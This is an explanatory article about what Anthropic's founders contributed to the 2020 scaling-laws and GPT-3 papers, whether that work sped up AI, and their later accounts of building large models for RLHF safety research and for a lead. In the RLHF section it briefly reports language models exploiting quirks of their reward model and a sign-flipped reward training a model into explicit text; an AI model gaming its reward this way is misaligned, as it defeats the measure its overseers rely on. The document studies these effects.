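# What Anthropic's founders have said about their part in GPT-3 and the scaling laws

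## The papers, the authors and what it means to accelerate AI

Anthropic is an American artificial-intelligence company that makes the Claude models. A group of researchers and managers founded it in January 2021, soon after leaving OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Several of the founders had spent their last years at OpenAI building language models far larger and more capable than earlier ones. Language models are programs that learn to predict text. Two papers from 2020 describe that work. One measured how a language model improves as it grows, and the other introduced GPT-3, then the largest model of its kind. Critics say the work brought powerful and possibly dangerous AI closer. Since 2021 the founders have discussed it in interviews, essays and podcasts, often speaking rather loosely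 about what the papers contain and who did what.

### The scaling-laws paper

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters. Researchers usually measure a model's size by how many parameters it has. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

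In January 2020 ten OpenAI researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study of how the loss depends on scale. They trained many Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or computing power, so long as the other two were not limiting the model. These curves are the scaling laws. The internal shape of the network hardly mattered, since varying its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by a few percent.

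For model size the law is:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13, or 88 trillion. Its value depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The important number is the exponent, 0.076, which is small. Doubling the size of a model multiplies its loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Halving the loss would require a model roughly 9,000 times larger.

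GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Under the law, GPT-3's loss should be (1.5/175)^0.076, or about 0.70, times GPT-2's, which is a drop of about 30%. In the paper's units, the loss falls from roughly 2.3 to 1.6. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.6 to choosing among five.

The calculation assumes that the amount of training data doesn't limit performance, but for GPT-3 it partly did. Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of its training text at the expense of its performance on new text. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the rule gives about a trillion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion. The 30% is therefore the improvement that size alone could produce, not a forecast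 of the loss GPT-3 actually reached.

It is also a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the study was about as big as GPT-2, more than a hundred times smaller than GPT-3. The researchers said they had no solid theory of why the laws held, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. They also worked out that the laws must fail at some point, because two of the curves eventually contradict each other. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing, give or take a factor of ten. (A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.) They described this point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later, took several thousand petaflop/s-days to train.

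The paper's practical advice was that, with ten times the computing power, one should train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data, and stop well before the loss levels off. "Big models may be more important than big data," Kaplan and colleagues wrote. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), links that advice directly to the development of large models such as GPT-3. Later research gave more weight to data.

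The team cited earlier measurements of power laws rather than presenting the laws as its own discovery. It also noted that another paper with similar predictions had appeared just after the team finished its own work.

### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the GPT-3 paper, lists what each of its 31 authors did. It credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with initially predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and then using the scaling laws to guide decisions about the size of the model and its data.

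GPT-3 was in most respects GPT-2 made bigger. The team kept the earlier architecture except for one change to how the network attends to distant words, and described its method as a fairly straightforward scaling up of the model, the data and the length of training. With 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model that uses all its parameters on every word. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the text used in training, after the team filtered it from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of supplied 22%, two collections of books 16%, and English Wikipedia 3%. The researchers sampled text more often if they judged it to be better, so the training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the filtered web archive.

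They also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to see whether the smooth curve would continue. The curve continued across a further hundredfold increase in computing power, with at most a slight bend at the end.

The paper's title refers to few-shot learning, a way of using such a model without changing its parameters. The standard practice in 2020 was fine-tuning, which changes the parameters by training the model further on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. In few-shot learning, the user puts worked examples, typically between 10 and 100, into the text that the model reads, and then adds an unfinished case. To get a translation from English to French, the user writes several English sentences with their French versions, then an English sentence alone, and the model continues the pattern. One-shot means a single example, and zero-shot means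 only an instruction.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. The best earlier model that answered without looking anything up had been fine-tuned for such questions and scored 60.5%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, compared with a previous best of 68%. It was weaker on another set of factual questions, taken from real searches, where it scored 29.9%, below the fine-tuned models. No version of GPT-3 could spell a word backwards.

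The team also tested whether people could recognise the model's writing. About 80 Americans per model read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time for GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. The authors connected this result with the risk of misuse.

In the oddest result, GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 80.2% of the time, while the next-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, did so less than 10% of the time. So the loss fell smoothly while at least one ability improved suddenly. Dario Amodei, who led the project and now runs Anthropic, emphasised this in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), saying that the fast change "hides beneath this very smooth change". Kaplan and colleagues had already warned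 that smooth improvement in the loss might conceal qualitative changes. OpenAI could use the scaling laws to predict that a larger model would be better at predicting text, but not what the model would then be able to do, which matters for any judgement about what the founders could have foreseen.

### Who the founders are and what they signed

The table lists the eight people whom at least some sources call founders of Anthropic. The job titles are from about 2020, and the contributions come from the two papers.

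| Founder | Role at OpenAI | Scaling-laws paper | GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research | Yes; gave guidance throughout | Yes; designed and led the research |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy | No | No |
| Jared Kaplan | Research consultant; physics professor at Johns Hopkins University | Yes; joint leader | Yes; predicted the gains from scale |
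| Sam McCandlish | Head of a team on the science of scaling | Yes; joint leader | Yes; led the analysis of scaling |
| Tom Brown | Researcher on efficient scaling | Yes; worked on the Transformer code | Yes; first author, built and trained the models |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | No; in the acknowledgements | Yes; led the analysis of ethical impacts |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | No; in the acknowledgements | No |
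| Ben Mann | Software engineer | No | Yes; second author, worked on data, models and training |

Most of the job descriptions come from OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a press statement with the same title as the paper. Olah's description comes from NeuronFeed's *Chris Olah*, a brief online profile that is weak evidence. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network.

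Four of the eight founders co-wrote both papers, and two, Clark and Mann, co-wrote only the one on GPT-3. Daniela Amodei and Olah co-wrote neither. The press has sometimes been unclear about this. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) says both Amodeis worked on GPT-3. Daniela Amodei may have done so as a manager, since OpenAI mentioned many supporters of the project besides the authors, but the paper's acknowledgements don't name her. When she told the Future of Life Institute that "our team is known for work like GPT-3", she was speaking for the group.

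The signatories also did not all do the same work. For GPT-3, Clark led the research on bias, human judgements of the model's writing and the model's wider effects on society, while Brown and Mann built the model. If somebody asked each of them whether he helped to speed up AI, their honest answers could well differ.

Dario Amodei's part was the largest, and accounts of it differ mainly in tone. On his website, he writes that he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI (2020), announcing his departure that December, described him as "collaborating with the team" to build them and setting the research direction jointly with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The contributions list in the GPT-3 paper, written before he left, supports his stronger claim. It also credits Alec Radford with first showing that language models can learn from a few examples, and Sutskever with advocating early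 for scaling them up, though neither was among Anthropic's founders.

The number of founders depends on whether Mann is counted, which is in dispute. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists the two Amodeis "together with our five other co-founders", which makes seven. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that a footnote describes Mann as "often referred to as a co-founder" and as part of the company since its founding, but leaves him out of the group that will control the founders' votes. Less than two weeks before the filing, Anthropic had called him "cofounder Ben Mann" in an announcement, and a spokesperson said after the filing that the word was still fair.

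Older statements mostly suggest seven founders. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that "a team of seven people" had moved over from OpenAI. Dario Amodei gave the same number at a public event in 2024, according to Dina, and a company video of the founders that year showed seven. Euronews' *Meet the Anthropic founders whose fortunes could grow by billions* (2026) also counts seven. Whether Mann counts as a founder clearly matters for control of the company, but it matters very little for the history of GPT-3, because he is the paper's second author and was in the group that left. Six of eight founders are named on the GPT-3 paper if he is included, and five of seven if he is not.

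### Three ways of speeding AI up

To accelerate AI is to make powerful systems arrive earlier than they otherwise would have. It is hard to judge whether these people did that, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had not done this work. Work like theirs in 2020 can accelerate AI in at least three ways.

One way to accelerate AI is to produce a better model. In mid-2020 GPT-3 could do things that no earlier system could, and whoever has such a model can use it, study it and build on it. How much time this saved depends on when somebody else would have made something similar, which might have been six months later if a rival was close behind, or years later if nobody else was trying. Few others could have tried, because the training run used about a hundred times the computing power that a model of GPT-2's size needed, and OpenAI did it on a large computing cluster that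 Microsoft provided.

Another way to accelerate AI is to publish a recipe. The scaling-laws paper gave the exponents of the scaling laws and advice on dividing a compute budget. The GPT-3 paper added the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for eight models, and the proportions of the training data. These details could save a competent team a good deal of trial and error.

But the confidence that scaling would work may have mattered more than the numbers. Shortly before GPT-3, other researchers had looked at the small gains on LAMBADA and argued that making hardware and datasets vastly larger was not the way forward. Brown and colleagues quoted them and replied, "We find that path is still promising." From then on, anyone proposing to spend heavily on a larger model could show funders GPT-3 as an example. The results also made a strong impression on outsiders. *Understanding the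 Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data, and that several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

There are reasons not to overstate the recipe's importance. One participant in that workshop compared models of this size to particle accelerators, which need many people with different skills to run them. A group without the engineers and the machines could do little with a published exponent, so the recipe would mainly have helped laboratories whose models were already close to the most capable of the day. OpenAI also wrote in its press statement, "We are probably approaching the limits of scaling," and added that GPT-3 would need new ideas to overcome its weaknesses. A reader who believed this would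 have had less reason to build a larger model.

The last way a paper can accelerate AI is by attracting money and competitors. A striking result changes what investors and executives are willing to pay for, even if they never read the paper. GPT-3 became the basis of OpenAI's first commercial product, a service through which other companies' software could send text to a model and receive an answer. Anthropic is another example. By June 2021 it had raised $124 million, which Tech Brew put at six and a half times the average for a first large round of investment, and the press featured GPT-3 prominently when introducing its founders. By March 2022 Dario Amodei was saying of large models that "it seems like everyone has one nowadays". This order of events is equally consistent with GPT-3 having set off a rush and with everyone having already been heading toward large models.

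These mechanisms call for different kinds of restraint. Someone worried only about spreading the method could have built GPT-3 without revealing how. Someone worried about attracting money and rivals could have published the research without selling access, although an impressive paper also attracts attention. Only someone worried about the model itself would have had to leave it unbuilt. A founder can therefore consistently accept responsibility for one kind of acceleration and deny another. "Somebody else would have built it" is also an incomplete defence. It may answer the charge about the model, but an early and very public success could still have drawn in people who would otherwise have come later or spent less.

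### Three questions for every statement

A founder can be uneasy about the work without regretting it, or proud of it without denying that it did harm. Three questions help distinguish these attitudes: whether the work sped up AI, whether that was bad, and whether the founder would now act differently. Founders regret the work, in the strict sense, only if they answer yes to all three.

Many coherent positions fall short of that. A person may agree that GPT-3 sped AI up and think this was good, because useful systems came sooner or because safety researchers had something real to study. Another may agree that the speed was bad but insist that they chose rightly, because less careful people would have done the same work a little later. That is a serious admission, but the speaker would do it again. A founder may also deny having affected the pace and still wish that OpenAI had handled the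 release differently, which is regret about the release rather than about acceleration.

The last of the three questions, "Would you act otherwise?", is ambiguous. It can mean with what the speaker knows today or with what they knew in 2020. Someone who says "knowing what came of it, no, I wouldn't publish that" concedes less than someone who says the danger was visible at the time. In 2020 the founders had good evidence that larger models would keep improving, but poor evidence about which abilities would appear, or when. A fair reader has to allow for that uncertainty, and should also notice when a speaker uses it as an excuse.

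A warm or sombre phrase can settle little, as a remark by Dario Amodei shows. When he left OpenAI, the company chose to quote him telling colleagues at a staff meeting in December 2020, "I'm really proud of the work we've done together." The remark is some evidence that he did not regret the work at the time, since pride in it is hard to reconcile with thinking it should never have happened. But he was thanking colleagues, not discussing the pace of AI, and he did not directly address any of the three questions.

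## The account that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were built for safety research

In July 2025 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Dario Amodei for the *Big Technology Podcast*. Kantrowitz suggested that nobody at OpenAI had been better placed to look after safety, since Amodei had run the GPT-3 project with half of the company's computing power. Amodei replied, of "the original reason for building GPT-2 and GPT-3", that "it was an outgrowth of the kind of AI alignment work" he and his colleagues were doing (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025).

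Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Amodei was referring to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. He said his team had tried it on GPT-1, the first model in the series, built by other people at OpenAI, and that "it wasn't working with the small language models". He said the scaling up that followed "was done in order to study these techniques".

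If Amodei is right, the models that critics most often hold against Anthropic's founders were first built for safety research. They may still have brought powerful AI closer, but the reason for building them is relevant to whether he should have acted differently. His account also depends on a technical claim about model size, which published experiments can test.

### What Amodei said in 2019

Amodei was already giving this explanation in 2019, before the years of criticism about GPT-3, so he didn't arrive at it in hindsight. The journalist Karen Hao, who told Democracy Now! that she spent three days inside OpenAI that year, quotes him in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with," he told her. It had to be strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Hao adds that GPT-1 was too limited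 for this. Both the purpose and the complaint about GPT-1 match the 2025 interview.

Her book came out only in 2025, but there is also published evidence from the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, September 2019) argues that people often express complex information about values in ordinary language. It calls learning from human judgements of language "a key to making RL [reinforcement learning] practical and safe". Amodei and Tom Brown were among its authors.

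Both records date from the year OpenAI announced GPT-2, so they are better evidence about why Amodei wanted GPT-3 than about how GPT-2 began. Hao reports that Alec Radford, who had developed GPT-1, already wanted to build something larger, and that his plans suited Amodei's safety project, so the two began working together. Calling safety research "the original reason" is therefore probably too strong for GPT-2, though it may fairly describe Amodei's own reason for joining in.

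Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who did not join Anthropic and had no stake in its reputation, also traced the work to safety research. In an interview titled *What could make AI conscious?*, he was told much the same objection, that OpenAI's results seemed to be more about showing the power of AI than about safety. Zaremba replied that some of the safety staff had tried to foresee what it would take to build artificial general intelligence and found that larger models were much better, and that in some sense "that was actually a result of safety work". His account differs from Amodei's in that he said scaling grew out of forecasting and treated human feedback as a separate example of safety work.

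Amodei also told Kantrowitz that safety and capabilities are so intertwined that "it's very hard to work on one and not the other". He held a similar view before GPT-1 existed. The programmer Jeff Kaufman talked with him in the summer of 2017 and wrote in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) that Amodei thought the research most valuable for safety also does a lot to solve present-day problems.

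### The argument, step by step

The modern form of RLHF dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano, Amodei, Brown and three co-authors used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Amodei told Kantrowitz that he, Christiano and some of Anthropic's co-founders had invented the technique. That is roughly fair, although Brown is the only other Anthropic founder on the paper. Researchers had long been building systems that learned from human judgements, and the 2017 team made the idea work with modern neural networks.

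With a language model, people read several outputs for the same prompt and choose the best. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every output a score. In the version OpenAI used for summaries in 2020, the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer one output to the other, so an output that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that score well. A model that pursues the score alone soon writes gibberish, so the training maximises a corrected reward:

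R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output and r is the score from the reward model. ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would write y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the adjusted model would. If training has made an output ten times more likely, the reward for that output falls by 2.3β. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to the original.

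The correction helps to explain why RLHF might fail on a weak model. Training mostly makes some of the things the model could already write more likely. If none of them is a sensible answer, people's preferences have little to work on. With that in mind, Amodei's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People express what they value mainly in language, by explaining, objecting and choosing between answers.
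2. A model can learn from such feedback only if it already handles language well enough to produce answers worth judging.
3. GPT-1 did not handle language well enough.
4. So researchers who wanted to study the method had to build something larger.

The first step is hard to dispute. Amodei also told Kantrowitz that RLHF was a precursor to what he called scalable supervision, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. In one proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that such methods require people and models to communicate, which people do in language. They also thought that language models were unlikely to be ready for the full versions of these tasks.

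The last step is weak because "larger" does not specify how much larger. GPT-2 had about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-1, and GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many as GPT-1. A reason to build a model larger than GPT-1 might justify GPT-2 without justifying GPT-3.

### What the experiments found about size

Ziegler and colleagues worked with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, about half the size of the full model. Workers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read passages from books, each with four possible continuations, and picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive one. The researchers adjusted the model using about 5,000 of these choices, and judges then preferred its text to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement.

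The models did worse at summarizing. After 60,000 human labels, they had become what the team called "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. The labellers preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts, though they liked the first three sentences of a post slightly better. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and a hurried worker can easily check it. The team wrote, "We believe the limiting factor in our experiments is data quality", and did not blame the size of the model.

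They also tested a model with 124 million parameters, almost exactly the size of GPT-1, using a program that rated how positive a text was in place of the human judges. After training on 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's judgments, the model scored nearly as well as when it trained on the ratings directly. So RLHF could work at GPT-1's size, at least for a simple goal. This suggests that by "wasn't working" Amodei meant that the method produced nothing useful, rather than that it could not run. It doesn't refute him, since writing cheerful text is very different from discussing values. None of the papers described here reports an attempt on GPT-1 itself, so his recollection is the only evidence of that failure.

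Researchers could even learn a safety lesson from a model of this generation. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers slept. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text.

A year later, after the GPT-3 paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) returned to summaries, with Amodei again a co-author. The team used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, collected judgements in large batches, and stayed in close contact with the labellers. Judges preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The smaller feedback model was less than twice the size of the 2019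 model that had copied, so better data and procedure probably account for much of the improvement.

Larger models still did better, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model clearly beat the 1.3-billion one. The researchers also trained reward models with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, and found that doubling the size raised their accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for doubling the data. Going from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters takes nearly five doublings, which would add more than eight points if that trend held. But there was little room for such a gain on this task, because the 6.7-billion reward model agreed with the labellers on news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

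The best-known result came from OpenAI in 2022, after the founders had left. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI adjusted GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to make InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs, mostly for prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted. The labellers preferred the outputs of the adjusted 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the unadjusted 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so by their preferences feedback improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Adjusting the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3's original training had needed.

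The large model was still useful for alignment. The adjusted 175-billion model did better than the adjusted 1.3-billion one, and the labellers preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. The adjusted 1.3-billion model was also slightly less truthful than an unadjusted model of the same size, unlike the larger adjusted models. But the experiment shows that researchers could study RLHF, and achieve large improvements with it, on a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Even for the 175-billion model, the team used a reward model of only 6 billion parameters, partly because training larger ones could be unstable.

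Anthropic's own experiments are more favourable to Amodei. Seven of the eight founders signed *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked people to converse with a model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers then used this feedback to train models of many sizes, and gave them standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The training made small models much worse at the tests, an effect known as an "alignment tax". Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before the training on tests without worked examples, and about as well on tests with them.

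The larger reward models in this study were also harder to exploit. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the language model and the other to check it. When the two scores diverge, the language model is exploiting quirks of the reward model used to train it. This happened later in training with larger reward models, which were also better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warn that alignment work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, that the benefits of modest alignment measures grow with model size.

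This supports the view that small models were not enough, but it only supports a need for roughly 13 to 52 billion parameters. The largest model Anthropic used for this research was less than a third the size of GPT-3.

The best evidence for 175 billion comes from outside these four experiments. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers asked models to rewrite a sentence containing offensive words by following written feedback. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

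| Parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| about 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| about 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| about 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

This is close to what Amodei described to Hao, a model that people can talk to and correct in words. Only the largest model was much good at it, and earlier feedback training did not make up for smaller size. The researchers tested no models between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so one with 30 or 50 billion might have been enough. The figures also come from one narrow task. They suggest that Amodei's hunch was a good one, but they cannot have been his reason, because nobody had them in 2019.

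The research supports moving well beyond GPT-1 and gives decent reasons to go beyond GPT-2, but the case for 175 billion parameters is weak. The founders' own published work fits this reading. Their OpenAI papers with Ziegler and Stiennon applied RLHF to models of at most 6.7 billion parameters. Their former colleagues published the InstructGPT results for the full-size GPT-3 fifteen months after Amodei had left.

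### Scaling for a lead

Hao reports a second motive, which better explains the size of GPT-3. OpenAI had warned about the dangers of GPT-2, and a larger model could make them worse. According to Hao, Amodei argued that the company should nevertheless scale up its language model as fast as possible, but not release it immediately. OpenAI would then have a powerful model before its rivals did, and careful people could use the lead time to work out how to make it safe.

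To have a lead, a lab has to build the biggest model it can. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot for one model. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. Some colleagues doubted that it would work, and others argued that growing the model in smaller steps would be more scientific and more predictable. According to Hao, he was adamant. Kantrowitz (2025), in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, similarly reports that OpenAI let Amodei use 50 to 60% of its computing power for a project that cost tens of millions of dollars. Some colleagues also complained to Kantrowitz that Amodei was too concerned with keeping the technology's potential secret, which is consistent with a plan to build the technology first and then hold it back.

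Other people at OpenAI had their own reasons for building GPT-3. Hao writes that Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, that the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted to raise its profile, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. In April 2019 a few researchers showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2 to overcome his doubts about Microsoft's investment. Even if Amodei cared only about safety, safety cannot have been the whole of "the original reason" for GPT-3.

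His two motives are compatible and to some extent depend on each other, since a lead does little for safety unless somebody uses the time, and RLHF was something to use it on. But they call for different approaches. A researcher who wants a model that can respond to feedback should increase the size gradually and pause once feedback begins to work, while getting a lead means building the largest model the hardware allows as soon as possible. Wherever these approaches differed, OpenAI took the one suited to getting a lead. Amodei was probably giving a true reason when he told Kantrowitz that the scaling was done to study RLHF, but he left out the reason that best explains why OpenAI built such a large model so quickly.

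A defender of Amodei could reasonably reply that in 2019 nobody knew how large a model had to be before people could usefully correct it in words. Abilities could appear suddenly as models grew, so stopping at 10 billion parameters might have meant stopping just short of that size. RLHF researchers also used the smaller versions of GPT-3. Stiennon and colleagues thank Brown and Ben Mann, among others, for training and evaluating the models they began with. The results on summaries and customers' prompts are weak evidence about scalable supervision, the larger aim, because a model that writes a good summary may still be very bad at helping a person find the flaw in an argument.

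The reply is more persuasive about the uncertainty than about the haste. Building the smaller versions did not require building the largest one, and uncertainty about where an ability appears is also a reason to scale up in steps, as some of Amodei's colleagues wanted. Amodei told Kantrowitz that he thought scalable supervision was "just starting to work many years later", so GPT-3 did not deliver it. The remaining argument is the need for a lead. That argument depended on OpenAI holding the model back, which Amodei did not control, and on keeping the method from rivals, although he and his colleagues published both the scaling laws and a detailed account of GPT-3. It also assumed that others were already competing, because a lead would not matter otherwise.

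## The account that others would have scaled up anyway

Dario Amodei's argument for building GPT-3 quickly assumed that other companies would soon build something similar. If he was right, refusing to do the work would have changed who built such a model first and perhaps little else. He has made versions of this argument several times since 2022, though seldom about GPT-3 itself. He has also said repeatedly that he and his co-founders saw the power of scaling before almost anyone else, which makes the argument harder to defend.

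### What Amodei has said would have happened anyway

Amodei made his fullest statement in August 2023, when Dwarkesh Patel asked him about Anthropic's hiring in the podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Patel asked whether he worried about drawing people into AI who would otherwise have gone into physics or finance, and who might later leave and raise money for their own projects. Amodei counted this among the side effects of deciding to build frontier models, the most capable of their time. Another, he said, was that "we're causing GPUs to exist". He presumably meant that Anthropic's demand for GPUs, the chips used to train AI, leads manufacturers to make more of them.

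He then played down the effect. He said Anthropic had not created the physicists' interest in machine learning, which was now the fashionable field, as finance had been twenty years earlier. Anthropic was adding to that interest at the margin, he said, and "a lot of that would have happened anyway". He added that "some of it wouldn't but it's all part of the calculus".

Neither man mentioned GPT-3 or the scaling laws in this exchange, so quoting it as Amodei's verdict on them is a stretch. His concession does apply to 2020, because if hiring thirty or forty physicists bids things up, GPT-3, then the most capable language model in the world, surely did too. His excuse applies less well. Machine learning was fashionable by 2023 whatever Anthropic did, but very large language models were not fashionable in early 2020, and GPT-3 is one of the reasons they became so.

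Earlier in the interview, just after Amodei had mentioned a document on scaling that he kept private, Patel asked what he would have done as a wartime physicist whom the government wanted for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Amodei saw little choice in a war with the Nazis, and added that one has to assume "it's going to be done within ten years or so by someone". Patel had specified that the physicist's contribution would be irreplaceable, but Amodei's answer treats it as replaceable after a delay. That delay matters enormously in this example, because the United States used the bomb in 1945, and ten years later the war that justified building it would have been long over. A physicist who knew that someone would eventually build the bomb would therefore still have had very little basis for deciding whether to help build it during the war.

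Amodei did not apply the comparison to his own work at OpenAI, and he warned in the same conversation that AI researchers could be deluding themselves about their importance.

Amodei's remark that "everyone has one nowadays", made to the Future of Life Institute in March 2022, is weaker evidence for this account than it sounds. The host had asked him for examples of existing models with the properties he was worried about. He named GPT-3, "which we helped build", then DeepMind's Gopher and Google's LaMDA, and mentioned others in China, South Korea and Israel. He was describing how common such models had become nearly two years after GPT-3, and did not say why.

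Dario Amodei made this claim most strongly in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", because the formula for building it is so simple. If one company doesn't build it, he argued, "others will do so nearly as fast", which still allows for some delay. He was arguing against the idea that anyone could halt AI in 2026, when companies on several continents were spending heavily on it. The claim is much more plausible for that year than for 2019.

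### The claim to have been first

In July 2023, a month before he spoke to Patel, Amodei explained at a conference why he had left OpenAI. In the transcript published in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he says his group believed, more than most people there, that models would keep improving almost without end if given more computing power. "I think we were among the first believers in it," he said, adding that the idea had since become much more widely accepted.

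He put it more strongly in early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said his future co-founders were "among the first to recognize" the scaling hypothesis, the belief that larger models and longer training are enough, or nearly enough, to produce general intelligence. "I can't overemphasize how unlikely it seemed at the time," he said. The group had measured the trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that they would hold for models costing $100 million, $1 billion or even $10 billion. OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed, but many people inside and outside the company did not. The introduction to the 2026 essay contains a similar claim, and the transistor passage comes near its end.

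Each believer in scaling mattered more if there were few others. Suppose that each company able to train a giant language model has a one-in-five chance of deciding to do it in any one year. The chance that none of k such companies tries is 0.8^k, which is about 11% for ten companies and 64% for two. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that companies decide independently. In practice, one company's success makes the others more likely to try, and critics say GPT-3 had this effect.

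Still, both claims can be true, because somebody has to be first to make even a discovery that is bound to happen. Amodei's account of the idea's history supports this. He told Patel that he came to his view gradually between 2014 and 2017, starting with experiments on speech recognition, and that Ilya Sutskever already held something like it when they met. He thought Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, might have been the first person who really knew it, and said that the number of people who understood it rose a lot in those years. An idea that several capable people reach within a few years probably doesn't depend on any one of them, and on this reading the founders were a year or two ahead of a growing number of others.

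That is the best version of the defence, but it accepts that the work may have brought powerful AI forward by as much as the founders' head start. Amodei has often treated a year or two as valuable. By Karen Hao's account, he wanted GPT-3 to be as large as possible so that OpenAI would have more lead time. In the 2026 essay he wants to slow autocracies down by a few years so that democracies can build AI more carefully. He could reply that time matters more once the systems are dangerous, and that an extra year in 2020, with only weak models to study, would have done little for safety. That reply is reasonable, but it is about how much a delay would have mattered, and it leaves open whether there would have been one.

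### Scaling before GPT-3

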